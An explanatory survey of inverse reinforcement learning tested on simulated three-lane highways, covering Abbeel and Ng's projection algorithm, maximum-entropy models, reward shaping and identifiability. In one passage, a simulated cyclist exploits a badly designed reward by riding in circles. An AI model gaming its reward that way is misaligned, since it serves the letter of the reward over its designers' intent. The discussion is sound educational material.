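# Driving simulators as tests of reward inference

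## Reward inference and why it is tested on simulated roads

Reward inference is the attempt to work out what someone values from what they do. A method takes a record of behaviour and looks for a reward function under which that behaviour makes sense. A reward function is a rule that gives each situation a number for how good it is. When the record consists of demonstrations of a task, machine-learning researchers call this inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). It reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts from a reward and searches for behaviour that collects a lot of it. Economists have a version called dynamic discrete choice. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) shows how close the two are, since both assume that people choose so as to maximise expected reward over time, and both recover the reward from the choices.

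Researchers have tested these methods on driving since 2004, often on simulated highways with a few lanes. Simulation avoids the risk of injury. More importantly, real drivers' reward functions are unknown, whereas an experimenter can write one into a simulator, withhold it from the method, and then compare it with the inferred reward function.

### The highway as a decision problem

The standard description of a task in this field is the Markov decision process (MDP). For example, if one car on a three-lane highway travels faster than all the others, the *states* of the MDP are the possible combinations of the car's lane and its distance from the nearest car in each lane. The *actions* are the driver's options, which here are steering to the left, middle or right lane. The *transition probabilities* are the chances of reaching each next state, given the present state and the action. They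 don't depend on anything earlier, which is what "Markov" refers to. The *reward function* R gives each state a number. The *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards more the further away they are. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of the same reward now.

A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. For example, a driver's policy could be to stay in the right lane whatever happens, or to keep right but move to the middle lane when a slower car is close ahead.

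Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of *features*, quantities that an observer can measure in each state:

R(s) = w · φ(s)

Here φ(s) is the list of feature values in state s, and w is the list of weights. For the toy highway, we can use two features. The first equals 1 when the car is in the right lane, the second equals 1 when the car touches another car, and each is 0 otherwise. With weights of 0.2 and −0.8, the reward is 0.2 for a step in the right lane, −0.8 for a step in contact with another car, and −0.6 for a step with both.

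The linear form buys a shortcut. For any policy π, one can add up each feature over the whole drive, discounting along the way, and average over the random behaviour of the traffic. The resulting totals are the *feature expectations*:

μ(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ φ(sₜ) | π ]

The value of the policy is then simply w · μ(π), and nothing else about the policy affects it. Say that the car that holds the right lane is in contact with another car in one step out of ten, on average. The car that swerves never touches anyone but spends three steps in ten in the middle lane. With γ = 0.9, a feature that always equals 1 adds up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, so the invented numbers come out like this:

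| Policy | Right-lane total | Contact total | Value if w = (0.2, −0.8) | Value if w = (0.3, −0.7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the right lane | 10 | 1 | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| Swerve when needed | 7 | 0 | 1.4 | 2.1 |

Swerving is the better of the two policies under the weights (0.2, −0.8), but changing each weight by a tenth makes it better to drive into whatever is in the way.

Reward inference reverses this problem. An observer who knows the features but not the weights sees the car swerve and tries to infer the reward from that behaviour. Let a be the right-lane weight and c the size of the crash penalty. Swerving beats holding the lane only if 7a > 10a − c, that is, if c > 3a. So this driver minds a step of contact more than three times as much as they like a step in the right lane. A whole range of weights meets this condition, and all of them fit the driving equally well.

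### Why infer a reward at all

The obvious alternative is to copy the driver. *Behaviour cloning* uses ordinary supervised learning to fit a direct map from states to actions. As Rawat and Rust point out, it doesn't need to assume that the driver's actions are optimal, which is an advantage. Its weakness on the road is drift. *Imitating Driver Behavior with Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017) describes how a small inaccuracy takes the car towards the side of the road, where there is little training data, so the copied rule predicts worse and the car can end up off the road.

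But drift alone does not justify reward inference, because generative adversarial imitation learning can imitate driving better than cloning without producing a reusable reward function. It trains a policy until a classifier can hardly distinguish its driving from the human's. The survey *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) reports that on recorded highway traffic, this method kept lanes and followed other cars more realistically than cloning did, particularly over longer runs.

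Knowing the reward makes it possible to answer questions that the record of behaviour does not cover. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars. The rate had varied so little that past behaviour could not show what a lower one would do, so economists estimated car owners' preferences under the existing tax and computed their choices under others. The same problem arises on a smaller scale on the toy highway. "Move to the middle lane when a car is close ahead" is a bad rule once the middle lane is full. Someone who has the correct weights for the driver's reward can work out a new policy for the new traffic.

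Abbeel and Ng chose driving for two reasons. First, drivers balance following distance, distance from the kerb and from pedestrians, a reasonable speed, perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane, and a reluctance to change lanes too often. Abbeel and Ng could both drive competently, but they did not believe they could write down the weights for "driving well". Engineers they had talked to adjusted rewards by hand until a system worked as intended. Second, parents teach teenagers to drive by demonstrating rather than by adjusting rewards.

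Their other reason was that a reward based on a recorded path fails on a highway. Earlier work on a robot arm had penalised any departure from the demonstrated movement, which suits an arm that has to repeat one motion. Highway traffic is different each time, so a path that was safe on one drive may run into a lorry on the next.

A driving reward is still hard to write down, and *Toward Efficient and Robust Behavior Models for Multi-Agent Driving Simulation* (2025) reconstructs a reward signal from real driving data instead of defining one manually. This difficulty is also a problem for simulator tests. To score a method against a true reward, the experimenter has to write one down first, which Abbeel and Ng doubted that a competent driver could do. The rewards in such tests are simple stand-ins for driving preferences, so recovering them is an easier problem than the one that motivated the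 method.

### Drivers who make mistakes

The inequality c > 3a rests on a driver who always picks the better policy. People lapse, and a single failure to swerve would contradict it. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, handled this by treating the demonstrator as noisy. Many probability distributions over paths reproduce the average feature totals in a set of demonstrations. They chose the one with the highest entropy, which is the one that expresses no preference among paths beyond what those totals require. It has a simple form:

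P(path) = exp(w · f(path)) / Z(w)

Here f(path) is the sum of the features along the path, and Z(w) is the sum of the same exponential over all possible paths, which makes the probabilities add to 1. Paths with equal reward are equally likely, and a path's probability grows exponentially with its reward.

Over ten steps on the toy highway, without discounting, a car that stays in the right lane but touches another car for one step collects a reward of 1.2, while a car that leaves the lane for three steps and touches nobody collects 1.4. Under the maximum-entropy model, the careful path is only about 1.2 times as likely as the careless one. Multiplying both weights by ten makes it about 7.4 times as likely. A perfect driver would behave identically with either set of weights, but in this model the size of the weights also measures how reliably the driver picks the better path.

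The formula is exact only when the outcome of every action is certain. For random outcomes, Ziebart and colleagues multiply in the transition probabilities, an approximation that assumes the randomness has a limited effect on behaviour. They applied the method to route choice by 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh, on a fixed road network. The assumption is harder to defend in traffic, where much of the skill lies in allowing for what other cars might do.

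Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, object to a different assumption of the standard model, that the driver sums reward over the whole future. People look a limited distance ahead, and how far depends on the situation. Kim and colleagues built this into the inference and tested it on a three-lane highway task that 47 people had driven. On episodes held back from training, their version correctly predicted the driver's action 71.8% of the time, against 62.9% for a standard method. The test can't show whether the inferred rewards are also closer to the truth, because nobody knows the drivers' true rewards.

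### Three kinds of simulated road

Small highway models are the most similar to the toy example, with a few lanes, a few actions and cars that move by simple rules. The experimenter controls the road, the traffic, the features, the true reward and, if the demonstrator is a program, how well it drives. The models are small partly because inference usually means solving the MDP repeatedly for different candidate rewards. According to Rawat and Rust, the computation needed for one sweep of the basic solution method is proportional to the number of actions times the square of the number of states. Five surrounding cars with ten possible positions each make 100,000 combinations, so with three actions and no shortcuts, a single sweep takes about 30 billion operations.

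Other simulators put a person at the controls. De Winter, van Leeuwen and Happee (2012) explain in *Advantages and Disadvantages of Driving Simulators* that the experimenter can still give every participant exactly the same road, weather and traffic, and can expose people to dangerous situations without physical risk. Measurement is also easier. In one comparison they cite, researchers could readily obtain the distance between the car and a stop line in the simulator but could not determine it with an instrumented vehicle.

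The experimenter cannot set the driver's own reward. The safety of the simulator may even distort it. De Winter and colleagues relay the worry that, without real danger, drivers get a false sense of safety. Someone who knows that a crash can't hurt them may well drive as if the crash penalty were small. A person also need not have one fixed reward. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Based Stochastic Driver Behavior Learning*, Ozkan, Rocque and Ma (2021) used a 3D simulator with a human driver to infer a distribution of cost functions for each person (a cost is a reward with the sign reversed), to capture the variety in that person's driving.

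Some experiments put a human driver on a small simulated highway. Lee, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Gap Between Self-Report and Behavioral Laboratory Measures*, had 47 students steer a car along three lanes with the arrow keys. Students earned points at a rate that rose with the square of the car's speed. A crash ended the run and deducted 200 points; the mean score was 1,183. The experimenters set these scoring rules, but the students still brought their own preferences to the task. Lee and colleagues concluded from the inferred rewards that impulsive participants placed a high value on irrational or risky situations. Kim and colleagues later reused the data.

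Some simulators are built on logs of real traffic. The one described in *Waymax* (Fu, Gulino and colleagues, 2023) draws on more than 100,000 nine-second snippets of driving and sets up each scene from the first second of the log. The experimenter then chooses whether the recording, a simple driving rule, or a learned model moves each vehicle. The traffic and the human driver in the log both start out real, but again there is no true reward to compare with. *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) applied the maximum-entropy model to recorded driving and evaluated the inferred reward by how close the paths chosen under it came to the human ones.

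In *DriveMLP* (2026), the other vehicles replay their recorded paths whatever the tested car does. This is deliberate, because the training reward uses the recorded driver as its reference, and that reference would lose its meaning if the other vehicles reacted. But once the tested car leaves its recorded path, a replayed vehicle may drive into it. *ReactSim-Bench* (2026) collects cases in which leaving the recorded path would lead to a collision or a near miss if the other vehicles did not react.

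### One highway per research group

For years, groups working on reward inference wrote their own small simulated highways. In *Designed for Flexibility*, a 2017 poster from a student summer programme at Carnegie Mellon University's Robotics Institute, Gologorsky explained that simulators for general research and gaming were complex to use and hard to tailor to a particular study. She compared three home-made highways, from 2004, 2010 and 2016, each of which suited its makers' purpose. Abbeel and Ng (2004) needed a road on which someone could demonstrate bad driving as well as good. Levine, Popović and Koltun (2010), in *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, needed new stretches of highway so they could show learned policies on road that had not been used in training. But when two methods have run on different highways, it is hard to tell whether the method or the road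 explains a difference in results.

Gologorsky proposed one environment that researchers could adjust to their needs. Its highway object keeps a list of every car, and every car links back to the highway, so the code for any car can read the state of everything on the road. Researchers can use this information to compute any feature a study needs. The code can check for collisions by going through the list, which takes little computation because most scenarios have fewer than 20 cars. Researchers can set the number of lanes, the number of cars and their starting positions. To add a new type of driver, such as an attentive or distracted one, they write a single function for how that car moves. A separate component handles input from a keyboard, a mouse or a wheel and pedals, which would let a program and a person drive on the same road. The poster presents the design and reports no reward-inference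 results from it.

Researchers did come to share a highway simulator, though in a different way. Lee and colleagues built their task on highway-env, a collection of driving environments that Leurent released in 2018. In 2022, *HMIway-Env* extended the same software with models of distracted and cautious driving, much the kind of variety that Gologorsky had asked for. But sharing the software did not create a shared test, since Lee and colleagues wrote their own scoring rule, crash penalty and list of 11 features to describe the state.

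## The 2004 three-lane highway experiment

The toy highway in the previous section is a simplified version of Abbeel and Ng's. In their simulator, the driver can only steer, because the car's speed is fixed at 25 m/s (56 mph), which is faster than every other car. Three of the five actions move the car smoothly into the left, middle or right lane. The other two take it off the road on the left or right and keep it parallel to the lanes. Leaving the road is sometimes the only way to avoid a crash.

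The simulator runs at ten steps a second and describes each step with 15 features. Five show whether the car is in one of the three lanes or off the road to the left or right. The other ten show the distance to the nearest car in the same lane, rounded to a whole number of car lengths between −7 and +2, with one feature for each value. A distance of 0 means a collision, so that feature also serves as the crash signal. No feature records a lane change, so the reward cannot represent a reluctance to change lanes too often, which Abbeel and Ng give as an example of what drivers care about.

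One of the two authors drove in five different styles for two minutes each, producing one 1,200-sample demonstration of each style. For each demonstration, the algorithm then had to find a policy that drove in the same style.

### The projection algorithm

The algorithm boils the demonstration down to its feature expectations, μ_E, and looks for policies with similar ones. Abbeel and Ng gave two versions. The simpler one, the *projection* algorithm, works as follows:

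1. Pick any starting policy and compute its feature expectations. Call these μ̄.
2. Subtract them from the demonstrator's: w = μ_E − μ̄. Use w as the feature weights of a trial reward, which is positive for whatever the demonstrator does more of and negative for whatever the demonstrator does less of.
3. Stop if the length of w is no more than a chosen tolerance ε.
4. Otherwise, find the best policy for the trial reward and compute its feature expectations, μ.
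5. Draw a line from μ̄ to μ, move μ̄ to the point on the line that is closest to μ_E, and return to step 2.

The formula for step 5 is:

μ̄(new) = μ̄ + α(μ − μ̄), where α = (μ − μ̄)·(μ_E − μ̄) / ‖μ − μ̄‖²

From the second round on, μ̄ is usually the vector of feature expectations of a *mixed policy*. Before the drive starts, a weighted random draw selects one of the policies found so far, and the car follows it throughout. The mixture's feature expectations are the weighted average of its members' feature expectations.

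In the toy highway example, the demonstrator drives in the right lane and swerves out of it when needed, for a right-lane total of 7 and a contact total of 0. Suppose the three other policies are holding the right lane (10, 1), holding the middle lane (0, 1), and driving in the middle lane but swerving into the right one when needed (3, 0). The algorithm starts from the policy of holding the right lane, whose totals are a distance of 3.16 from the demonstrator's.

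| Round | Trial weights (right lane, contact) | Best policy for them | New mixture | Distance left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (−3, −1) | Hold the middle lane | (7, 1) | 1 |
| 2 | (0, −1) | Swerve from the middle lane | (6.76, 0.94) | 0.97 |
| 3 | (0.24, −0.94) | Swerve from the right lane | (7, 0) | 0 |

The first trial reward penalises the right lane, although the demonstrator spends most of the drive there, because the starting policy spent even more time there. By round 3 the crash penalty is four times the right-lane weight, which meets the condition c > 3a from the previous section. But in round 2 the two swerving policies were tied for best. The algorithm stops at the first reward that gets it close enough to the demonstrator, so if it had picked the other policy, it would have found the demonstrator's policy then and stopped at the weights (0, −1), which describe a driver who is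 indifferent to lanes.

Abbeel and Ng's other version, the *max-margin* algorithm, finds the weights under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by the widest margin. A support vector machine, a standard type of classifier, solves the same problem when it separates two groups of points. In a test on a large grid, the projection version needed slightly fewer rounds than the max-margin version.

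Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues (2019), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe*, showed that the projection algorithm is a case of Frank-Wolfe, a general optimisation method from 1956. This connection explains why the algorithm is practical. The feature expectations that policies can achieve form a many-sided solid whose corners come from deterministic policies. The number of these policies can be as large as the number of actions raised to the power of the number of states, far too many to list. But at each step the Frank-Wolfe method needs only the corner furthest in a given direction, which ordinary reinforcement learning can find. Zahavy and colleagues also note that when demonstrations are short, the estimated μ_E may be a set of totals that no policy could produce, and one must then restrict α to between 0 and 1 to keep the mixture valid.

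Step 4 takes the most computation because it requires solving the whole driving task again in every round. Abbeel and Ng solved a discretised version of the task. *Learning to Drive using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Deep Q-Networks* (2016) kept the projection method but, to handle larger state spaces, used a neural network for this step that estimates the long-run reward of each action.

### What the guarantee covers

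Why should matching 15 totals be enough, when nobody knows how much the driver cares about each? Abbeel and Ng's argument takes one line. If the true reward has weights w\*, the difference in value between a policy π and the demonstrator is

|w\*·μ(π) − w\*·μ_E| ≤ ‖w\*‖ · ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖ ≤ ε

The first step uses the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, by which the dot product of two vectors is never larger than the product of their lengths. The second uses Abbeel and Ng's assumption that the absolute values of the true reward weights add up to at most 1, so the weight vector's length is also at most 1. If a policy's totals are within ε of the demonstrator's, its reward is therefore at most ε lower than the demonstrator's under any linear reward on that scale.

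After round 2 in the toy example, the mixture is 0.97 away from the demonstrator. Under the weights (0.2, −0.8), the demonstrator's driving is worth 1.4 and the mixture 0.6. The loss of 0.8 is within the limit, which the algorithm ensures without being given the weights. If the true reward is not quite linear in the features, the possible loss grows in proportion to the largest error in the linear approximation.

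The guarantee concerns totals, and very different driving can produce similar totals. After round 1, the toy mixture exactly matches the demonstrator's right-lane total of 7 by holding the right lane on 70% of drives and the middle lane on the other 30%, without ever swerving. *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming* (Syed, Bowling and Schapire, 2008) showed how to convert such a mixture into a single policy with the same totals. Abbeel and Ng suggested having a person choose from the individual policies the algorithm has found. When the algorithm stops, at least one of these does nearly as well as the demonstrator under the true reward, but which one depends on the unknown weights. With 15 features, 16 candidates are enough.

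Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, pointed out that the guarantee also keeps the learner's performance close to the demonstrator's when the demonstrator is bad. They built a similar three-lane highway with features for collisions, leaving the road and speed. One demonstrator drove slowly and tried to hit cars. Both that demonstrator and the projection algorithm's policy had 2.23 collisions per second. Syed and Schapire's own algorithm assumes that the experimenter knows which features are good and which are bad, and its policy had no collisions. That is plainly better for someone who wants a safe car, but the algorithm would be useless for finding out whether a driver likes to crash, because the experimenter has already told it that collisions are bad.

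The distance between two sets of feature totals also ignores how much each feature matters. Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tested this on a highway modelled partly on the 2004 one. Their single demonstration avoided every car and changed lanes at random. They used the largest gap in any feature total to calculate an upper limit on how much worse other policies could be. The limit was 5.51 for a safe policy that preferred the right lane and 4.11 for a policy that tried to hit cars. The dangerous policy looked better because its lane use was closer to the demonstration's, and collisions are rare compared with being in a lane. When they instead based the limit on which rewards the demonstration made likely, the safe policy correctly came out better, at 0.85 compared with 2.44 for the dangerous one.

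### Five driving styles

Abbeel and Ng wanted to see whether the algorithm would reproduce whatever style it was shown, however bad the driving.

- *Nice*: avoid collisions above all, then prefer the right lane to the middle, the middle to the left, and any lane to leaving the road.
- *Nasty*: hit as many cars as possible.
- *Right lane nice*: drive in the right lane, but leave the road to avoid hitting cars in it.
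- *Right lane nasty*: drive off the road on the right, but come back to hit cars in the right lane.
- *Middle lane*: stay in the middle lane and ignore all other cars, which means crashing into any that are in the way.

For each style, they ran the algorithm for 30 rounds and picked a policy by inspection. They published figures for six of the 15 features:

| Style | Figure | Collision | Off-road left | Left lane | Middle lane | Right lane | Off-road right |
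|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nice | Demonstrator | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | 0.1325 | 0.2033 | 0.5983 | 0.0658 |
| | Learned policy | 0.0001 | 0.0004 | 0.0904 | 0.2287 | 0.6041 | 0.0764 |
| | Weight | −0.0767 | −0.0439 | 0.0077 | 0.0078 | 0.0318 | −0.0035 |
| Nasty | Demonstrator | 0.1167 | 0.0000 | 0.0633 | 0.4667 | 0.4700 | 0.0000 |
| | Learned policy | 0.1332 | 0.0000 | 0.1045 | 0.3196 | 0.5759 | 0.0000 |
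| | Weight | 0.2340 | −0.1098 | 0.0092 | 0.0487 | 0.0576 | −0.0056 |
| Right lane nice | Demonstrator | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | 0.0033 | 0.7058 | 0.2908 |
| | Learned policy | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | 0.7447 | 0.2554 |
| | Weight | −0.1056 | −0.0051 | −0.0573 | −0.0386 | 0.0929 | 0.0081 |
| Right lane nasty | Demonstrator | 0.0600 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | 0.0033 | 0.2908 | 0.7058 |
| | Learned policy | 0.0569 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | 0.2666 | 0.7334 |
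| | Weight | 0.1079 | −0.0001 | −0.0487 | −0.0666 | 0.0590 | 0.0564 |
| Middle lane | Demonstrator | 0.0600 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | 1.0000 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 |
| | Learned policy | 0.0542 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | 1.0000 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 |
| | Weight | 0.0094 | −0.0108 | −0.2765 | 0.8126 | −0.5099 | −0.0154 |

Abbeel and Ng call these figures feature expectations, but the demonstrators' figures appear to be plain shares of time. Each is a multiple of 1/1,200, and those for the five positions add up to 1. For example, the nasty demonstrator's 0.1167 corresponds to 140 of 1,200 samples, or 14 seconds of contact in two minutes.

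The learned policies resemble the demonstrations. The nice policy is in contact with another car in about one step out of 10,000, and the right-lane-nice policy leaves the road about a quarter of the time and hits nobody. The nasty policy matches its teacher least closely. It spends more time in contact with other cars than its teacher did, and only 32% of its time in the middle lane, against the teacher's 47%. If the teacher had cared only about being in the middle lane, this policy would have earned almost a third less reward than the teacher.

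One of the two right-lane demonstrations has 847 samples in the right lane, 349 off the road and 4 in the middle lane. The other has the same counts, but with the right-lane and off-road figures swapped. Two separate drives by hand would be very unlikely to match in this way to the tenth of a second, so it may be unwise to count the demonstrations as independent tests.

### Reading the weights

The published weights give each demonstration a score, as on the toy highway. For the nice demonstrator under the nice weights, leaving out the features that are 0, the sum is

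0.0077 × 0.1325 + 0.0078 × 0.2033 + 0.0318 × 0.5983 − 0.0035 × 0.0658 ≈ 0.021

The same calculation for the other combinations gives:

| | Nice weights | Nasty weights |
|---|---|---|
| Nice demonstrator | 0.021 | 0.045 |
| Nasty demonstrator | 0.010 | 0.078 |

Each demonstrator scores higher than the other under the weights inferred from their own driving. Under the nice weights, collisions lower the nasty demonstrator's score by about 0.009, which is most of the difference between the two. Under the nasty weights, the nice demonstrator still gets a fair score, mainly for using the right lane.

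These sums leave out nine of the 15 features, all the distances other than 0. The missing weights, such as the one on being one car length behind another car, could change the scores considerably. The right-lane-nasty style suggests that they matter. On the six published weights, a step in the right lane earns 0.0590 and a step off the road on the right earns 0.0564, while contact earns extra. A car that stayed in the right lane would apparently score slightly better than one that kept leaving it, since it would hit the cars there anyway. Yet the learned policy spends 73% of its time off the road, presumably because of the unpublished distance weights.

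It is also risky to read the published weights as preferences. In the projection algorithm, each weight is the difference between the demonstrator's figure and the current mixture's. *Quantum Algorithm for Apprenticeship Learning* (2025) explains that the max-margin version uses the same differences, scaled to a length of 1. Since the shares of time in the five positions add up to 1 for both the demonstrator and the mixture, the five position weights must sum to zero, and they do in all five styles, apart from rounding.

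This gives the middle-lane style strange weights of 0.81 for the middle lane, −0.51 for the right lane, and only about −0.01 for leaving the road on either side. Taken literally, these weights mean the driver would far rather drive on the grass than in the right lane. A simpler explanation is that the mixture had spent a lot of time in the right lane and hardly any off the road, so there was little off-road driving left to correct. Abbeel and Ng say that the weights generally make intuitive sense but that their theory guarantees nothing about them.

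### One drive instead of 19,000

The guarantee so far has assumed that the demonstrator's feature expectations are known exactly. In practice they come from a limited number of drives. Abbeel and Ng proved that the following number of independent drives, m, is enough:

m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² · ln(2k/δ)

Here k is the number of features, and δ is the accepted chance of failure. The term ε(1 − γ) is the normalised error, the permitted loss as a fraction of the largest total reward the scale allows. With 15 features, a normalised error of 0.1 and 95% confidence, the formula gives 3,000 × ln 600, or about 19,000 drives, whereas Abbeel and Ng used one per style. At two minutes each, 19,000 drives would take about 640 hours.

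The bound gives a sufficient number of drives, but it is very conservative because the proof limits the error in each feature separately and then allows for all 15 estimates being wrong by the maximum amount at once. Syed and Schapire derived a version that depends much less on the number of features, and they believed it applied to the projection algorithm too. For the same highway, their version still gives about 11,500 drives.

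Brown and Niekum later called such figures too loose to be useful in practice. On small grid tasks, their own method needed only one demonstration to give a limit on the loss that would have required 23,146 demonstrations under Syed and Schapire's formula. Trinh, Chen and Brown (2022), in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reported that Abbeel and Ng's formula would require 1,624,056 demonstrations for a small grid. That number matches four features, a discount factor of 0.95 and a permitted loss of 0.1 in the total reward, which is 20 times stricter than a normalised error of 0.1. The required number of demonstrations grows with the square of the strictness, so much of the difference from 19,000 comes from how error is defined.

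Abbeel and Ng found evidence in a separate experiment that far fewer demonstrations can be enough. They generated random rewards on a 128-by-128 grid with 64 features and sampled drives from the optimal policy. For 64 features, the formula gives about 100,000 drives at the same error and confidence, but the algorithm came close to the demonstrator's performance after only a few. It needed even fewer when they told it which features carried any reward, an early sign of the trouble it would later have with many irrelevant features. However, the scoring was generous, because they reported the best policy in the set that the algorithm returned, and identifying that policy requires knowing the true reward.

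Success on the grid also doesn't show whether two minutes of highway driving are enough. Collisions are rare for a careful driver, so 1,200 samples without one can't distinguish a driver who never crashes from one who crashes every ten minutes. The same two minutes provide much more information about common features, such as the share of time spent in each lane.

The highway experiment also lacked a specified true reward, which is what makes a simulator so useful for these tests. Abbeel and Ng never wrote one down for the five styles, so they could not calculate how much reward the learned policies lost. One of the authors did the driving and knew which style each drive was meant to show. Someone picked the policies in the table after looking through the candidates, which probably made the match look better than an automatic choice would have. Abbeel and Ng compared their algorithm with simple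 copying methods on the grid, but not on the highway. The experiment shows that the algorithm can turn a short demonstration into a policy with a recognisably similar style, even when that style is to hit other cars, but it could not show whether the inferred reward is anything like the driver's own.

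## Why many rewards fit the same driving, and how success is measured

If Abbeel and Ng had written a true reward into their simulator, they could have compared it with the inferred one. That comparison would be hard to interpret, because very different rewards can lead to the same driving, and a small difference between two rewards can be enough for one of them to lead to a crash.

### Three changes that leave the best driving alone

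The simplest change is *rescaling*. Multiplying every weight by the same positive number multiplies the value of every policy by that number, so the best policy stays the best. If all the weights are zero, every policy has the same value, so any demonstration is optimal, as Ziebart and colleagues point out. A method that looks only for a reward under which the driver is optimal could therefore return all zeros.

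*Adding a constant* to the reward for every step is also harmless. On the 2004 highway, one can do this through the weights. The car is always in exactly one of five positions, so the five position features always sum to 1. Adding 0.05 to all five weights therefore adds 0.05 to the reward for every step, whatever the car does. For the nice style, the weights become:

| | Off-road left | Left lane | Middle lane | Right lane | Off-road right |
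|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published weight | −0.0439 | 0.0077 | 0.0078 | 0.0318 | −0.0035 |
| After adding 0.05 | 0.0061 | 0.0577 | 0.0578 | 0.0818 | 0.0465 |

Under the published weights, the nice demonstrator scored 0.021 and the nasty one 0.010. They now score 0.071 and 0.060, so the gap is unchanged. But leaving the road on either side now earns a reward instead of a penalty. The sign of a position weight therefore means nothing by itself. The weights can show that a driver likes the grass less than the right lane, but not that the driver dislikes the grass.

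Adding the same constant to the reward at every step leaves the best policy unchanged only if all runs last equally long or go on forever. If a crash ends the run, a positive constant becomes a bonus for lasting longer and can change the best policy.

The third change is *potential-based shaping*, from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. Give every state s any number Φ(s), called its potential, and add the following to the reward for moving from s to s′:

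F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose the potential is 1 in the right lane and 0 elsewhere, with γ = 0.9. Moving into the right lane now earns an extra 0.9, moving out of it costs 1, and each step of staying there costs 0.1. A car that starts in the right lane and stays there loses 0.1 a step, which adds up to 1 after discounting. A car that leaves at once and never returns also loses 1. A car that leaves and comes straight back loses 1, gains 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 on its return, and then loses 0.81 over the rest of the drive, so it loses 1 as well. Each step adds a potential that the next step subtracts, and only the potential of the starting state is left. Every policy loses the same amount, so the best one doesn't change. (If runs can end, the end state needs a potential of 0, or the total would depend on how the run ended.)

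A driver with the original weights doesn't care about lane changes, but someone who inferred the shaped reward might conclude that the driver enjoys moving into the right lane and hates leaving it. This error matters because a reluctance to change lanes is one of the preferences a researcher might hope to find.

Ng and colleagues wanted to help reinforcement learning by adding hints to the reward. Klassen's (2016) lecture slides on their paper, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, give an example of a hint that went wrong. Two researchers had rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but had not penalised it for riding away. It learned to ride in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. If the hint is instead based on changes in a potential that rises towards the goal, riding away loses about as much reward as riding closer gains, so the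 cyclist no longer benefits from circling.

Ng and colleagues also showed that rescaling and shaping are the only changes that preserve the best policies in every environment. (Adding a constant is shaping with the same potential in every state.) Many other changes are harmless in one environment but may not be in another. On the toy highway, swerving is the best policy whenever the crash penalty is more than three times the right-lane weight. It therefore remains best when (0.1, −0.9) replaces (0.2, −0.8), although this change is neither rescaling nor shaping. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends the 1999 result to the full set of changes that preserve the best policies in a given task.

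### What unlimited data would leave open

A perfect driver reveals only inequalities such as c > 3a, but a noisy driver also reveals how bad they consider each mistake by how often they make it. Under the maximum-entropy model, with a known amount of noise, unlimited data would give the exact probability of every action in every state the driver reaches.

Even that would not determine the reward. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that if the reward can depend on both state and action, behaviour determines it only up to shaping, however rich the data. A small highway with 100,000 states and three actions, for example, has 300,000 rewards to infer. The action probabilities in each state must add to 1, so the policy supplies only 200,000 independent numbers, which leaves one free number per state, its potential. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026)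 adds that rewards in states the demonstrator never reaches can also take any value.

One reward that fits perfectly, given in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025), is the logarithm of the probability that the driver takes each action. If a driver close behind another car swerves 90% of the time, the reward in that situation is log 0.9 ≈ −0.11 for swerving and log 0.1 ≈ −2.30 for staying. This reward reproduces the driver's behaviour exactly, but it only records the driver's habits and has no separate terms for lanes or crashes.

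Such a reward also depends on the road it was learned on. If a reward depends on the state the car actually reaches, shaping leaves the optimal driving unchanged on every road. A reward that depends only on the current state and action has to average the shaping over the possible next states, using the training road's transition probabilities. If other cars behave differently on a new road, that average is wrong and the shaping no longer cancels out.

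Many driving tests avoid most of this ambiguity by letting the reward depend only on the state. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, a noisy driver's behaviour then determines the reward up to a constant, provided that every non-constant potential would make the reward depend on the action as well. But a highway like the 2004 one, where the tested car's speed is fixed, doesn't meet this condition if the other cars ignore the tested car. Steering can't change how far ahead the nearest car in the left lane is, so a potential based on that distance adds a term that doesn't depend on the action. The driver's choices therefore can't reveal whether the driver likes or dislikes the left lane being busy. Limiting the reward to a short list of features can remove this ambiguity, but only by assuming in advance that the driver doesn't care how busy that lane is.

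### Measures that compare driving

Several measures of success compare the learned policy's driving with the demonstrator's, which doesn't require a true reward.

The *distance between feature expectations* is ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖, the quantity that the projection algorithm reduces. A small distance guarantees a small loss of reward, but the loss can also be small when the distance is large. On the toy highway, swerving out of the right lane and swerving out of the middle lane give totals of (7, 0) and (3, 0), which are a distance of 4 apart, but a driver who only minds contact finds them equally good. Rawat and Rust also note that a distance of zero doesn't mean the weights are right.

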